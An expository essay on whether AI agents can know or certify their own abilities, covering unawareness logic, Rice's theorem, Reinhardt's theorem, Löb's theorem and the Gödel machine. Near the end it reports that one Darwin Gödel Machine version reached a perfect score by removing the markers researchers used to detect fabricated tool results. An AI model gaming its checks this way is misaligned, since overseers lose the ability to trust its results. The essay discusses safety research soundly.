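An agent can think of some tasks that are missing from its log, such as translating a Sumerian tablet, and admit that it does not know whether it could do them. Schipper (2014), in *Unawareness*, contrasts this lack of information with a lack of conception, where someone has never thought of the possibility. Economists and logicians call this lack of conception unawareness.

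Being aware of something, in Schipper's sense, means taking it into account. Language models have read about most tasks that have a name, but a model may still be unaware of such a task in this sense if it leaves the task out when it estimates how much of an office's work it could do.

Ordinary logics of knowledge handle this badly. In them, an agent knows a statement if it is true in every situation the agent considers possible. "The shipment either needs a phytosanitary certificate or it does not" is true in every situation, so the agent counts as knowing it, even if it has never heard of such certificates. As Halpern and Rêgo explain in *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness*, Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern dealt with this in the late 1980s by giving each agent a list of the statements it is aware of. The agent still "implicitly" knows whatever is true in all the situations it considers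 possible, but it "explicitly" knows only the statements among these that are on its list.

Schipper criticizes the idea of implicit knowledge by comparing it to Isaac Newton saying that he knows the theory of relativity but isn't aware of it. Explicit knowledge matters more here because an agent can use it when deciding which jobs to accept.

### The 1998 impossibility theorem

Some economists tried to describe unawareness without a separate list, using only what an agent knows and does not know. *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) gives the example of a man who hires a builder and does not foresee that city regulations will prevent him from putting his driveway where he wants it. He does not know that the regulations forbid it, and he does not know that he doesn't know, because regulations have never crossed his mind. The example suggests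 defining unawareness as not knowing something and not knowing that one doesn't know it.

A story about Dr Watson shows what can go wrong. The dog barks if a man breaks into the house, and the cat howls if a strange dog gets in. On a quiet night, Watson fails to work out that nobody came. He does not know whether there was a burglar, and he does not know that he doesn't know, so he seems to be unaware of the possibility. But in this model, Watson is unaware of a burglar on exactly the quiet nights, and he is aware that a night could be quiet. The model therefore implies that he is aware of being unaware of a burglar.

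Dekel and colleagues set out three conditions that rule out such results. Here E is any event, such as the city forbidding the driveway.

- Plausibility: if an agent is unaware of E, it does not know E, and it does not know that it doesn't know E.
- KU introspection: an agent never knows that it is unaware of E in particular.
- AU introspection: if an agent is unaware of E, it is also unaware that it is unaware of E.

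They then proved that these conditions rule out unawareness in a standard model if the agent also knows everything that is true in every possible state of the world, an assumption called necessitation. Schipper gives a short version of the proof. Suppose the agent is unaware of E, and let S be the statement "the agent is unaware of E".

1. By AU introspection, the agent is unaware of S.
2. By plausibility, it therefore does not know that it doesn't know S.
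3. By KU introspection, it never knows S in any state, so "the agent does not know S" is true in every state.
4. By necessitation, it knows everything that is true in every state, so it does know that it doesn't know S.

The last step contradicts the second, so the agent cannot be unaware of E. Giving up necessitation does not help much if an agent still knows whatever follows from what it knows. According to *How is non-knowledge represented in economic theory?* (2012), the theorem then implies that an agent unaware of even one thing knows nothing.

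The theorem is about a type of model, and real agents are plainly unaware of many things. In these models, a statement is the set of states in which it is true, so all statements that are true in every state count as the same statement. An agent that knows it is either raining or not raining therefore knows every other statement that is true in every state, including statements about things it has never conceived of. Fagin and Halpern's lists avoid this problem because an agent can be aware of one such statement and unaware of another.

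Some logicians doubt that the theorem shows even this much. Fritz and Lederman (2016), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)*, distinguish three notions of awareness and argue that standard models may well be adequate for two. *A partial-state space model of unawareness* (2024) disputes the second half of the plausibility condition, which the second step of the proof uses.

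### Knowing that something is missing

Under KU introspection, an agent cannot know that it is unaware of a particular thing, but it can know that it is unaware of something. A family doctor who sends a patient to a cancer specialist knows that the specialist is aware of treatments that she herself is not. She cannot say which ones, because naming them would require being aware of them.

Halpern and Rêgo made it possible to express this by adding "there is" and "for all" to Fagin and Halpern's logic. If X means "the agent explicitly knows that" and A means "the agent is aware of", the doctor's knowledge of her own unawareness has the form

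X(∃x ¬A x)

This means that the agent knows there is some statement x that it is not aware of. The similar formula ∃x X(¬A x) means that there is a particular statement that the agent knows it is unaware of. Under the usual assumptions, the second formula is never true, while the first can be.

In the original logic, an agent could never be unsure whether its awareness was complete, a flaw that the same authors later corrected. In every situation the agent considered possible, the same statements existed and it was aware of the same ones, so its awareness had a gap in all of those situations or in none.

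Halpern and Rêgo (2009), in *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness Revisited*, let each possible situation have its own vocabulary. Suppose an agent is aware of translation and software repair. It can consider possible both a situation in which these are the only kinds of work and one in which there is also a kind called p, where p is only a label for something the agent has not conceived of. The agent is then unsure whether it is aware of everything. With more labels it can represent more than one gap, and it can also know that another agent knows a fact that it is itself unaware of.

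It is therefore logically possible for an AI system to know that there are kinds of task it has not thought of, or to be unsure whether there are any. If new kinds of task keep turning up in its log, it can use the Good-Turing estimate to work out roughly how much of its future work will be of kinds it has not yet met, including kinds it has not yet imagined. But it cannot list or try out the kinds it has not imagined, and it can refer to one only indirectly, as the doctor can refer to "whatever the specialist would suggest".

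Tests that a system writes for itself have a serious limit, because they leave out every task the system is unaware of, and it will not notice the omission. A random sample of real requests avoids this problem because other people supply the tasks. The 29 successes that support a claim about nine tenths of an office's work can include jobs that neither the agent nor its testers would have thought of. Testers who invent all the tasks themselves face the same limit as the system, so a benchmark of 10,000 invented tasks may be weaker evidence about that office than a few hundred requests drawn at random from its inbox.

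## Does a theorem rule out self-certification of generality?

Testing an agent on a sample of tasks can support a claim that it is general, but only with some chance of error and only for tasks like those in the sample. A proof would have neither limitation. If an agent could prove from its own code that it will do at least nine tenths of some range of tasks, the proof would cover tasks that neither the agent nor its testers had imagined. Majumdar argues that no agent can certify itself this way. His argument relies on Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in the theory of computation that follows from the undecidability of the halting problem.

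### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The halting problem is to work out, from a program's code and its input, whether the program will finish or run for ever. No program can do this correctly in every case, a result that goes back to Alan Turing's work in 1936.

To see why, suppose somebody had written such a program, H. We could then write a second program, D, which takes the code of any program p and uses H to predict whether p will finish when given its own code as input. If H predicts that p will finish, D goes into an endless loop. If H predicts that p will run forever, D stops. When we run D on its own code, it loops if H predicts that it will finish, and finishes if H predicts that it will loop. H is wrong either way, so no such program exists.

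Rice's theorem extends this to almost any question about a program's behaviour. If a property depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, and some programs have it while others don't, then no program can correctly tell, for every program, whether that program has the property.

For example, suppose a checker could tell whether any given program translates French invoices correctly. We could use it to find out whether a program M finishes on an input i, by writing a new program N that does two things:

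1. Run M on i and ignore the result.
2. Translate the user's invoice with a program that is known to translate correctly.

If M finishes, N then translates every invoice correctly, but if M runs for ever, N translates nothing. The checker's verdict on N therefore solves the halting problem for M. No program can do that in every case, so the checker cannot exist. The same proof works for any property that a program with no output lacks. If a program with no output has the property, we can apply the proof to the opposite property.

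### Majumdar's theorem

Majumdar fixes the tasks, their distribution, the performance measure and the resource budget. He then considers a certifier, a program that takes an agent's description and always finishes with a yes or no. The certifier is sound if every agent it approves is an AGI by his nine axioms, and complete if it approves every such AGI. He concludes in Theorem 7.1 that no certifier is both sound and complete. He argues that Rice's theorem applies because being an AGI depends only on an agent's behaviour, and some agents qualify while others do not.

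He adds a corollary about self-knowledge, that no agent can contain a sound and complete procedure for deciding the question. He therefore concludes that self-improvement is "ill-posed" if it relies on an agent certifying that it, or its successor, is an AGI.

Even if all this were correct, the limit would not be specific to self-knowledge, because the theorem applies in the same way to a program that the developer runs on the agent from outside.

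### One procedure for every agent

Theorem 7.1 concerns a certifier that must be right about every agent. The corollary seems to concern an agent that judges only itself, but its proof runs the agent's internal procedure on the descriptions of all other agents and requires correct answers about them too. The proof therefore does not rule out an agent that judges itself correctly but judges others badly.

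Rice's theorem sets no limit on deciding whether a single given agent is general. The answer is either "yes" or "no", so a program that just prints one of those words is correct. This doesn't help anyone find out which word to print, but it shows that undecidability applies only to infinite sets of questions. Whether a particular agent can prove the answer about itself depends on the agent.

In *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior*, Jilk (2016) uses Rice's theorem to argue that no automated procedure can verify the good behaviour of every agent, but adds that a developer might still prove by hand that a particular agent behaves well. The proof is easy for an agent that never acts, but he expects it to be much harder for one that learns, because it has to cover every possible history of inputs and the developer has to repeat it after each change to the code.

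At most, the corollary could rule out a universal self-assessment module that developers could attach to any agent and that would always answer correctly.

### Agents with a time limit

Rice's theorem does not rule out even that module for the agents Majumdar defines. The theorem covers all programs, including those that run forever, whereas his agents must stay within a budget of computation and time. If the budget is one hour per task and M takes three hours, the program N has no time left to translate anything and fails, as it would if M never finished. N succeeds only if M finishes within the hour, and a certifier can check this by running M for an hour.

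With a fixed budget, Theorem 7.1 is false for agents that read and write discrete symbols, because the kind of certifier it rules out does exist. An agent that can take only a million steps on a task can read at most a million symbols and write at most a million, so it can behave in only finitely many ways. A certifier could run the agent on every possible sequence of inputs (and of coin tosses, if it acts at random), record its behaviour in an enormous table, and then look up whether agents with that table qualify. There are finitely many possible tables, so a list with the right verdict for each one exists, even if nobody knows how to write it.

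In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) ask a related question, whether a program can tell if a proposed update would improve an agent. They find a boundary similar to Majumdar's, though they do not discuss Majumdar. They prove that, without time limits, no certifier can accept all the real improvements and nothing else. For any certifier, they construct an update that runs the certifier on the update itself, then performs badly if the verdict is "accept" and well if it is "reject".

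This construction fails if updates have a time limit. The certifier has to run each update up to the limit, so it takes longer than the limit to finish. An update that runs the certifier first will run out of time before it can do anything else. Moser and colleagues show that, with a time limit, a certifier can be right about every update by running each one up to the limit.

They also warn that a timed score can mislead. Suppose a program does ten tasks correctly, but too slowly for any of them to count. With each update, the program does one more task fast enough to count but stops doing one of the slow ones. After five updates, the timed score has risen from 0 to 5, while the number of tasks the program would eventually complete has fallen from 10 to 5. This problem doesn't affect a claim of generality if the certifier uses the same resource limits as the claim, because a task that exceeds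 the claim's time limit is a failure anyway.

Agents built on language models fit this description fairly well. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), Melo, Máximo and colleagues point out that an ordinary neural network always finishes because it does a fixed amount of computation for each output. An agent that runs the network in a loop might run forever, but a cap on the number of steps, like the one Barkan and colleagues set in their software-repair tests, prevents an endless loop. The agent's tools need time limits too, since it can write and run a program that never stops.

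### Unlimited tasks

If there are finitely many tasks, the certifier can run the agent on all of them and add up the weights of those the agent passes. When the environment involves chance, the certifier also has to follow every possible course of events. Moser and colleagues prove that the certifier can calculate the exact expected score if there are finitely many actions and observations, the number of steps is fixed, computation at each step is limited, and all the probabilities and rewards are computable fractions.

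A certifier can also handle an endless list of tasks if it can compute how common each task is and whether the agent passes it. Suppose the claim is that the agent passes tasks that make up at least 90% of the work. The certifier runs tasks until it has covered 98% of the work. If the agent has passed 95%, the claim is true whatever happens on the remaining 2%. If it has passed only 85%, the claim is false, because the rest can raise this to 87% at most. If it has passed 89%, the rest could still decide the result, so the certifier has to run more tasks. It will eventually reach the right verdict unless the true share is exactly 90%.

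A similar difficulty can arise within a task if the certifier can only approximate the agent's score, because no program can always tell whether two computable numbers are equal. Moser and colleagues suggest accepting only candidates that beat the required score by a known margin.

An exact verdict can be impossible for an agent at the threshold. Suppose the first task makes up half of the work, the second a quarter, the third an eighth and so on, and later tasks allow more time. An agent always fails the second task. On each of the other tasks, it first runs some program M for n steps, where n is the task's number. If M has finished by then, the agent fails the task on purpose. Otherwise, it does the task properly.

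This agent fails exactly 25% of the work if M never finishes, and slightly more if it does. A certifier that could always tell whether such agents fail at most 25% of the work would solve the halting problem. But if M finishes at step 1,000, the extra failures make up only one part in 2⁹⁹⁹ of the work, which no user would ever notice.

### Certifiers that need not answer

A certifier that can also return "don't know" may be sound. It could approve an agent only when given a formal proof that the agent qualifies, and return "don't know" for the rest. The proof checker would still need an outside check because, as Yampolskiy notes, an error could make a self-verifier wrongly report that it is correct.

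The Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, applies this idea to self-improvement. It is a design for a program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change will raise its expected utility. Moser and colleagues show that, without time limits, a certifier of this kind must miss infinitely many real improvements. But it will never approve a harmful change if its proof system is sound.

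Self-improvement that relies on certification is therefore possible in principle, though it may be slow. It is also not "ill-posed" in the usual mathematical sense, which covers problems without a definite solution. Even the halting problem has a definite answer for every program. A system could also improve itself without certifying that it is an AGI, because it would only need good evidence that each new version was better than the last.

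The impossibility still holds if the certifier is allowed occasional mistakes. Moser and colleagues consider a certifier that tosses coins and may be wrong up to a third of the time on each question. An ordinary program could work through every possible sequence of tosses and adopt the more common verdict, which would always be right. But they have already shown that no program can achieve this without time limits. Sampling tests don't conflict with this result, because they give reliable verdicts only on agents some distance from the threshold.

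### When failure has no proof

In Proposition 7.1, Majumdar claims that if a formal theory proves only truths and a computer can check its proofs, then it contains no formula that is provable for exactly those agents that are AGIs. He argues that if there were such a formula, a program could judge any agent by searching in parallel for a proof that the agent is an AGI and a proof that it is not. One of the searches would succeed, he argues, which would contradict Theorem 7.1.

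But the formula would guarantee a proof only for agents that are AGIs. If an agent is not an AGI, there might be no proof either way, and both searches could go on forever.

Halting is a counterexample to this reasoning. If a program finishes, the record of its run proves that it does, so ordinary arithmetic can prove "this program finishes" for exactly the programs that finish. Halting therefore has the kind of formula that Majumdar's argument is meant to exclude, even though it is undecidable.

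For the breadth axiom, the answer can depend on whether the claim says that an agent fails "less than 25%" or "at most 25%" of the work. If the claim says "less than 25%" and the agent's result on each task is computable, a finite number of tests can prove the claim whenever it is true. If the claim says "at most 25%", the agent that runs M satisfies it only if M never finishes, and no theory that proves only truths can prove every true claim of this kind.

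### The cost of running every case

In practice, the amount of computation that checking requires is a far greater obstacle than undecidability. Melo and colleagues note that a system whose inputs are L bits long has 2ᴸ possible inputs. A message of 125 characters, at eight bits each, has 1,000 bits, so there are about 10³⁰¹ messages of that length. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) gives the example of chess. The game is finite, so exhaustive search could solve it in principle, but it has about 10⁴⁴ positions.

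Majumdar also suggests limiting the certification procedure to the agent's own computational budget, or to a separate fixed one. An agent with one hour of computation cannot run itself for an hour on each of a million tasks. This limits self-certification by exhaustive testing, but the limit follows from arithmetic, not from Rice's theorem. It does not apply to a general proof or a random sample, since neither requires running every case.

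### A forecast that defeats itself

A much simpler argument does show a limit on what any agent can know about itself. An agent told to forecast which of two buttons it will press, and then to press the other one, cannot both forecast correctly and follow the instruction.

A tester can also guarantee that the agent is wrong about its own success. The tester asks the agent to forecast its result by writing "pass" or "fail", and passes it only if it writes "fail". Either forecast is wrong, and no amount of intelligence or computing power will help. Asking for a percentage makes little difference. If the tester passes the agent only when it puts its chance of passing below 50%, the forecast will always be off by at least 50 percentage points.

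An outsider could predict the agent's result correctly, for instance by running a copy of the agent. But if the outsider announced a prediction to an agent instructed to defy it, the outsider would be wrong too. The difficulty arises because the prediction affects the result, so an agent would face it even with complete information about itself.

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in 1950 that no calculating machine could predict all of its own future behaviour, even in a world that obeyed classical physics. One difficulty is that the machine's predictions are part of the behaviour it has to predict. His conclusion concerns complete prediction, but a claim of generality does not require an agent to predict its result on every task.

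Self-defeating forecasts therefore have little effect on generality. The agent in the "pass" or "fail" test can still pass by writing "fail". If one task in a thousand is of this kind, at least 0.1% of the agent's forecasts will be wrong, but it can still estimate its overall success rate accurately.

The problem is more serious if claiming to be general changes how the agent works. Imagine an agent that does every job well until it announces that it is general, and then refuses all work. Before the announcement, an outsider can truthfully call it general, but the agent can never truthfully say so itself. Some possible agents therefore cannot certify their own generality. This results from their odd design, and it does not apply to an agent whose work is unaffected by what it announces.

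### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure in 2007 that no program can compute exactly, for a reason that has nothing to do with self-reference by the agent. Their "universal intelligence" is an agent's expected reward in all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more:

Υ(A) = Σₑ 2^(−K(e)) × V(A, e)

Here A is the agent, e is an environment, and V is the total reward the agent can expect to earn there, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(e) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program about one in a million. The formula supplies the task weights that many definitions of generality leave unspecified, though the weights depend on the language the programs are written in.

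The main uncomputable part is K. If a program could calculate K, a short program could search for the first string with a complexity above a million bits and print it. But that short program would describe the string in far fewer than a million bits, which is a contradiction.

Any program that produces an environment sets an upper limit on K, because K is no greater than that program's length. Confirming that no shorter program would do requires knowing that the shorter programs still running will never produce the environment, which is the halting problem again. Two further difficulties are that no program can always determine whether another program will keep responding to an agent, as an environment must, and that the rewards may have to be added up over an unlimited future.

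An outsider would face all these difficulties too. In 2011, Legg and Joel Veness estimated a version of the measure by using randomly sampled programs as environments and cutting off any that ran for too long. In principle, an agent could estimate its own score the same way.

### Similar arguments about safety

Rice's theorem fits Jilk's question about safety better than Majumdar's about generality. Jilk defines good behaviour as a set of acceptable histories of inputs and actions, and asks whether an agent will always stay within it. He sets no limit on his agents' resources or the length of their histories. Sampling is also less useful for judging safety, because a single bad action violates Jilk's standard, while a claim of generality allows some failures.

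However, developers can impose safety from outside. Jilk describes a "governor" that checks each action an agent proposes and lets through only those that meet the standard. Melo and colleagues describe a filter that replaces any unacceptable output with an acceptable default. If the standard is computable, the whole system complies even if nobody can verify the agent inside it. Developers cannot impose generality this way, because a filter that blocks a bad translation can supply a good one only if it can translate.

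In *The Ineliminable Anchor*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) apply the halting problem to whether a system will keep its goal forever. They imagine systems that each run some program and change their goal if the program finishes. No algorithm can tell, for every such system, whether its goal will last, so they conclude that oversight has to include checks while a system is operating. Such checks may well be wise, but the theorem does not show that every system needs them, since some systems may have simple proofs that their goal will never change.

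Gumbau Mezquita replies to Melo and colleagues, who hold that properties such as alignment become decidable for systems that always halt. He grants that a program can in principle check any one fixed, finite system. But a 1950 theorem by Boris Trakhtenbrot implies that no algorithm can certify a property across all finite systems. Gumbau Mezquita argues that an AGI needs this wider guarantee because it may rewrite itself into any of them. A claim that a system is general now, with stated resources, needs only a check of that one system. The wider guarantee matters if the claim also covers the system's future versions.

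Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a certificate that it will stay safe. This again confuses a limit on certifying all systems with a limit on certifying a particular one. Suppose a program answers every question with the same number, then rewrites itself so that the next version answers with the next number up. Its behaviour never stops changing, but it is easy to prove that every version will always reply. His theorem requires a rewriting rule that would ruin other programs, and the proof still holds under such a rule. An agent that kept rewriting itself could therefore, in principle, prove that an ability would survive, if it made only changes it had proved would preserve that ability.

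## Can a machine know both which program it is and that its beliefs are true?

An agent that proves something about its own later versions has to know which program it is, because the proof starts from its code. Knowing that whatever it proves is true would also give it a reason to rely on the result. Logicians have shown that an idealised machine can know either of these things, but not both. They reached this conclusion through an older dispute about whether the human mind is a machine.

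### Lucas and Benacerraf

In 1931, Kurt Gödel showed how to take any consistent formal system that can do simple arithmetic and write a sentence that amounts to "this sentence is unprovable in the system". A consistent system cannot prove this sentence, so the sentence is true. Koellner (2018) explains that this seemed relevant to the mind because people outside the system appear able to recognise a truth that the system cannot prove.

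Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argued from this that minds are not machines. A machine follows fixed rules, so the arithmetical truths it can produce are the theorems of some formal system. Lucas imagines a game in which a "mechanist" presents a machine as a model of the mind. Lucas replies with the machine's Gödel sentence, which he can see is true but the machine cannot prove. The mechanist can add the sentence to the machine's axioms, but the enlarged machine has a new Gödel sentence. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, if Lucas is right, nobody could build a machine with the same cognitive abilities as a human, even in principle.

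But Gödel's theorem shows only that the sentence is true if the system is consistent, and the machine can prove this conditional statement too. To conclude that the sentence is true, Lucas has to know that the machine is consistent. Gödel's second theorem implies that a consistent machine of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. Lucas thinks a mind may reasonably assert that it is consistent, so he is claiming a kind of self-knowledge that the machine lacks.

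Benacerraf (1967), in *God, the Devil, and Gödel*, worked out what follows if we allow him this. Suppose you can prove only what is true. You can then prove that you are consistent, because truths never contradict each other. Now take some program W and make three assumptions:

- You can prove that W can do basic arithmetic.
- You can prove that you can prove everything W can.
- W can prove everything you can.

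You can use the second assumption and your own consistency to prove that W is consistent, and the first assumption lets you state this in the form that Gödel's theorem requires. By the third assumption, W can prove it too. But by Gödel's theorem, a program of this kind that proves its own consistency is inconsistent, and W is consistent because it proves only truths. The three assumptions therefore cannot all be true of any program.

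Lucas would give up the third and conclude that no machine can match him. Benacerraf points out that one could give up either of the others instead. You might be a machine whose program is too complicated for you to work out. Coming across a copy would not help. If you could read its code and prove the first two assumptions about it, the contradiction would return, even if you never realised the program was your own.

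In *Satan stultified* (1968), Lucas accepts Benacerraf's point that the argument needs philosophical premises as well as mathematical ones. That leaves open Benacerraf's alternative that the mind could be a machine that does not know which machine it is.

### Reinhardt's contradiction

In the 1980s, William Reinhardt proved that a machine cannot consistently claim "I am a Turing machine, and I know which one", as a catalogue entry for Carlson (2000), *Knowledge, machines, and the consistency of Reinhardt's strong mechanistic thesis*, puts it. A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory.

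The machine in the theorem produces an endless list of sentences about arithmetic, programs and its own knowledge. It "knows" a sentence if that sentence appears anywhere on the list. The theorem shows that no machine can meet all of these conditions:

- It knows logic and basic arithmetic, and it knows whatever follows from other things it knows.
- It is truthful, meaning that every sentence on its list is true.
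- It knows that it is truthful.
- It knows its own code, meaning that there is a particular program that it knows to be the one producing its list.

The last condition requires more than access to the code. A machine could have a copy of its own program in memory without knowing that this program produces its list.

To derive the contradiction, number all programs, and say that a program "lists" a number if it prints that number at some point. Since the machine knows its own code, it can write a program e that runs a copy of the machine. Whenever the sentence "program n does not list n" appears in the copy's output, e prints n. So for every n,

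e lists n ⇔ the machine knows that program n does not list n

The machine also knows that this equivalence holds, because it built e from its own code. Now put e itself in place of n:

1. Suppose that e lists e. Then the machine knows that e does not list e.
2. Whatever the machine knows is true, so e does not list e. This contradicts the supposition, so e does not list e.
3. The machine can follow steps 1 and 2 for itself, because it knows how e works and knows that it is truthful. It therefore knows that e does not list e.
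4. By the equivalence, e lists e, which contradicts step 2.

Alexander (2011), in *A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge*, gives a short formal version of the proof and notes that it uses the machine's knowledge of its own truthfulness only once, in what is step 3 here. If K means "the machine knows that", truthfulness is K(φ) → φ for every sentence φ, and knowledge of truthfulness is K(K(φ) → φ). Earlier writers often treated knowledge of truthfulness as an ordinary rule of knowledge and concluded simply that a machine cannot know its own code.

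If the machine is truthful but does not know that it is, the argument stops at step 2 without a contradiction. Program e does not list e, and the machine never finds this out. An outsider who knew the machine's code and that it was truthful could easily work this out. So an outsider can know some facts about a machine that the machine itself cannot know, though this one has no practical use.

### Two ways out

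Reinhardt conjectured that a truthful machine could know that it was truthful and that it was some program or other, as long as it did not know which. Carlson proved this. The difference lies in the order of two logical operations. In simplified form, Carlson's machine satisfies the first of these statements, and Reinhardt's theorem rules out the second:

K(∃e: program e produces my knowledge)

∃e: K(program e produces my knowledge)

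Carlson's machine knows that it runs some program but not which one, much as a raffle organiser who has sold every ticket knows that somebody holds the winning one but may not know who. The machine cannot carry out Reinhardt's argument, because it does not know which program e should run.

Carlson's proof is difficult. As Alexander (2015) explains in *Fast-collapsing theories*, it divides knowledge into stages, so that what the machine knows at one stage can be about what it knew at earlier ones. The stages continue past all the whole numbers into the infinite ordinals, which extend counting beyond infinity. At certain points, moving to later stages adds nothing to what the machine knows about the earlier ones, and this lets Carlson combine the stages into a single kind of knowledge. Alexander found a simpler proof for a machine that knows less about its own knowledge. For instance, his machine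 can know something without knowing that it knows it.

Alexander (2014), in *A machine that knows its own code*, took the other approach. For each number n, he started with a set of axioms containing logic, arithmetic, some rules about knowledge, and the statement that the machine knows exactly what program n lists. For each set, a computer can write a program that lists everything that follows from the axioms.

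For most values of n, the statement about program n is false, because program n does something else. But Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result about programs that refer to themselves, guarantees that for some n, program n produces the same list as the program written from its axioms, which makes the statement true. The other axioms are also true, so everything that follows from the axioms is true. The machine is therefore truthful and knows its exact code. It does not know that it is truthful, because it cannot conclude this from its axioms.

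Adding the missing axiom, "whatever I know is true," to the machine produces a different program, and the axioms then have to refer to the new program's code. By Reinhardt's argument, the new machine is not truthful, so the added sentence, which was true of the old machine, is false of the new one. *The Rule of Global Necessitation* (Alexander, 2012) deals with this by separating the axioms the machine trusts completely from those that are true of it but that it may not know. The machine's truthfulness can safely belong to the second group.

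### Machines that vouch for each other

If a machine cannot establish its own truthfulness, another machine might do so for it. *Self-referential theories* (Alexander, 2020) constructs an infinite family of truthful systems in which each system knows the exact code of every other. Each can also assert that the systems below it in a ranking are truthful, provided that no path down the ranking goes on forever. In a small family, a supervisor could therefore know its own code, its assistant's code, and that the assistant is truthful, but it would still not know that it is truthful itself.

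The two cannot solve this by confirming each other's truthfulness. If the assistant also knew both codes and knew that the supervisor was truthful, the supervisor could run the assistant's program until it listed the sentence "if the supervisor knows that e does not list e, then e does not list e", where e is the program in Reinhardt's argument for the supervisor. The supervisor knows that the assistant is truthful, so it would accept the sentence. Reinhardt's argument needs only this instance of the supervisor's own truthfulness, so the contradiction follows.

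### What an AGI would list on command

The machines in these theorems are lists of sentences, and it is not obvious how their "knowledge" relates to an AGI's. To connect the two, Alexander proposes in *Short-circuiting the definition of mathematical knowledge for an Artificial General Intelligence* that an AGI knows a sentence if it would eventually include that sentence when told to list everything it knows. He restricts the definition to sentences about arithmetic and about the AGI's own knowledge.

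The command contains the word "know", but this doesn't make the definition circular, because the AGI's response depends on how the AGI understands the word, not on how philosophers define it. Alexander compares this with asking pocket calculators for 0⁰. Some display 1 and others display an error message, and we could define "the 0⁰ of this calculator" as whatever it displays.

He also considers a version in which we ask the AGI about one sentence at a time and it answers yes or no. This is a poor definition for an idealised knower. Suppose the AGI never says yes to a falsehood, but says yes to every axiom of arithmetic and to everything that follows in a single step from two sentences it has accepted. It would then say yes to every theorem of arithmetic, and we could solve the halting problem, which is impossible, by asking it "do you know that this program finishes?" A list avoids this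 problem because it can go on forever, so a sentence that has not appeared yet may still appear later.

Under this definition, Reinhardt's theorem applies to every AGI that is obedient, never runs out of time or memory, and knows the required logic and arithmetic. Carlson's and Alexander's constructions prove that some machine has the stated self-knowledge, but that machine might not be an AGI. Alexander counts them only as evidence that an AGI could have it too.

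Current language models are far from meeting these conditions. A model told to keep listing things it knew would eventually list something false. Such a model isn't truthful, which is a much simpler reason why it cannot know that it is.

### Löb's theorem

Martin Löb's 1955 theorem sharpens the problem for systems that act on proofs. Let T be a formal system that includes arithmetic, and let □φ mean "T proves φ". T is sound if everything it proves is true. The formula □φ → φ states this for a single sentence φ, meaning "if T proves φ, then φ is true". Löb showed that T can prove this formula only if it also proves φ itself.

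The proof uses Gödel's method to write a sentence ψ that amounts to "if T proves this sentence, then φ". More exactly, T proves

ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ)

The argument then runs as follows:

1. If T proves ψ, it can also prove that it does so, and from these two facts it proves φ. T can check this reasoning, so it proves □ψ → □φ.
2. We are assuming that T proves □φ → φ. Together with step 1, this gives □ψ → φ.
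3. By the equivalence, □ψ → φ is the same as ψ, so T has proved ψ.
4. Since T has proved ψ, it can also prove □ψ.
5. From steps 2 and 4, T proves φ.

If φ is "0 = 1", then □φ → φ means that T never proves 0 = 1, or in other words that T is consistent. By Löb's theorem, a system that proves this also proves 0 = 1. This is Gödel's second theorem again. A system that proved □φ → φ for every sentence would prove every sentence, including the false ones.

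A sound system T therefore cannot prove its own soundness. Even without Löb's theorem, such a proof would be weak evidence because it would be epistemically circular. Given the theorem, the proof would show that the system that produced it is unsound. A stronger system can prove that T is sound, but it cannot prove its own soundness.

### The Gödel machine and its successors

Löb's theorem poses a problem for the Gödel machine, Schmidhuber's self-rewriting program. The machine starts with axioms describing its hardware, code, environment and goals. Part of the program searches for a proof that switching to a new version now would bring higher expected utility than continuing to search.

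Some changes raise no special difficulty. If the new version has a faster sorting routine, the machine can prove directly that the routine gives the same results in less time. But suppose the new version would also act on proofs, using the same formal system T. The present version cannot work through every proof that its successor might find, so it would like to argue in general terms:

1. The new version will take an action only if T proves that the action is good.
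2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. So every action that the new version takes will be good.

The second line asserts that T is sound, which a sound T cannot prove. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this the "Löbian obstacle" in 2013. The machine could give its successor a weaker system that T can prove sound, but then each generation would reason with a weaker system than the last.

The obstacle is only that the machine has no general justification for trusting another reasoner like itself. It can still act on any proof it finds, because it is designed to do so without first proving that its proofs are reliable. It can also approve a particular successor if it has a direct proof that this successor will behave well.

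*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces proof with testing. It starts with a coding agent that edits its own harness but not the underlying language model. The system tests each new version on programming tasks and keeps an archive of versions to build on, including some that are not the best so far. In the main experiment, the success rate on SWE-bench repairs rose from 20% to 50%.

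Löb's theorem does not apply to this method, because a test result can support a change without proof that the system's reasoning is sound. But the usual limits of testing apply, and tests can also reward the wrong thing. When Zhang and colleagues tried to reduce how often agents made up tool results, one version got a perfect score by removing the markers the researchers used to detect the problem.

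### Trust without certainty

Probability offers an alternative to proof and testing. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, shows how a program can assign probabilities to mathematical sentences it has not yet proved or refuted, and place a good deal of trust in its own later opinions.

Garrabrant and colleagues describe the probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true, so a price of 70 cents corresponds to a probability of 70%. The prices change as the program proves more theorems. The program is a logical inductor if no trader that runs reasonably fast can make unlimited profits from its prices while risking only a limited loss. For example, if the program kept pricing a large class of true sentences at 60 cents, a trader that spotted the pattern could keep buying and make unlimited profits, so a logical inductor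 must eventually raise those prices. They constructed a program that meets this standard.

The standard implies a form of self-trust. Suppose the inductor thinks it equally likely that its probability for some sentence next year will be 90% or 30%. Its probability today should be about

0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 30% = 60%

If it learned only that next year's figure would be above 90%, it should now give the sentence a probability of roughly 90% or more. It treats its later self as better informed. These relations become accurate in the long run, but the theorem gives no bound on how long that takes.

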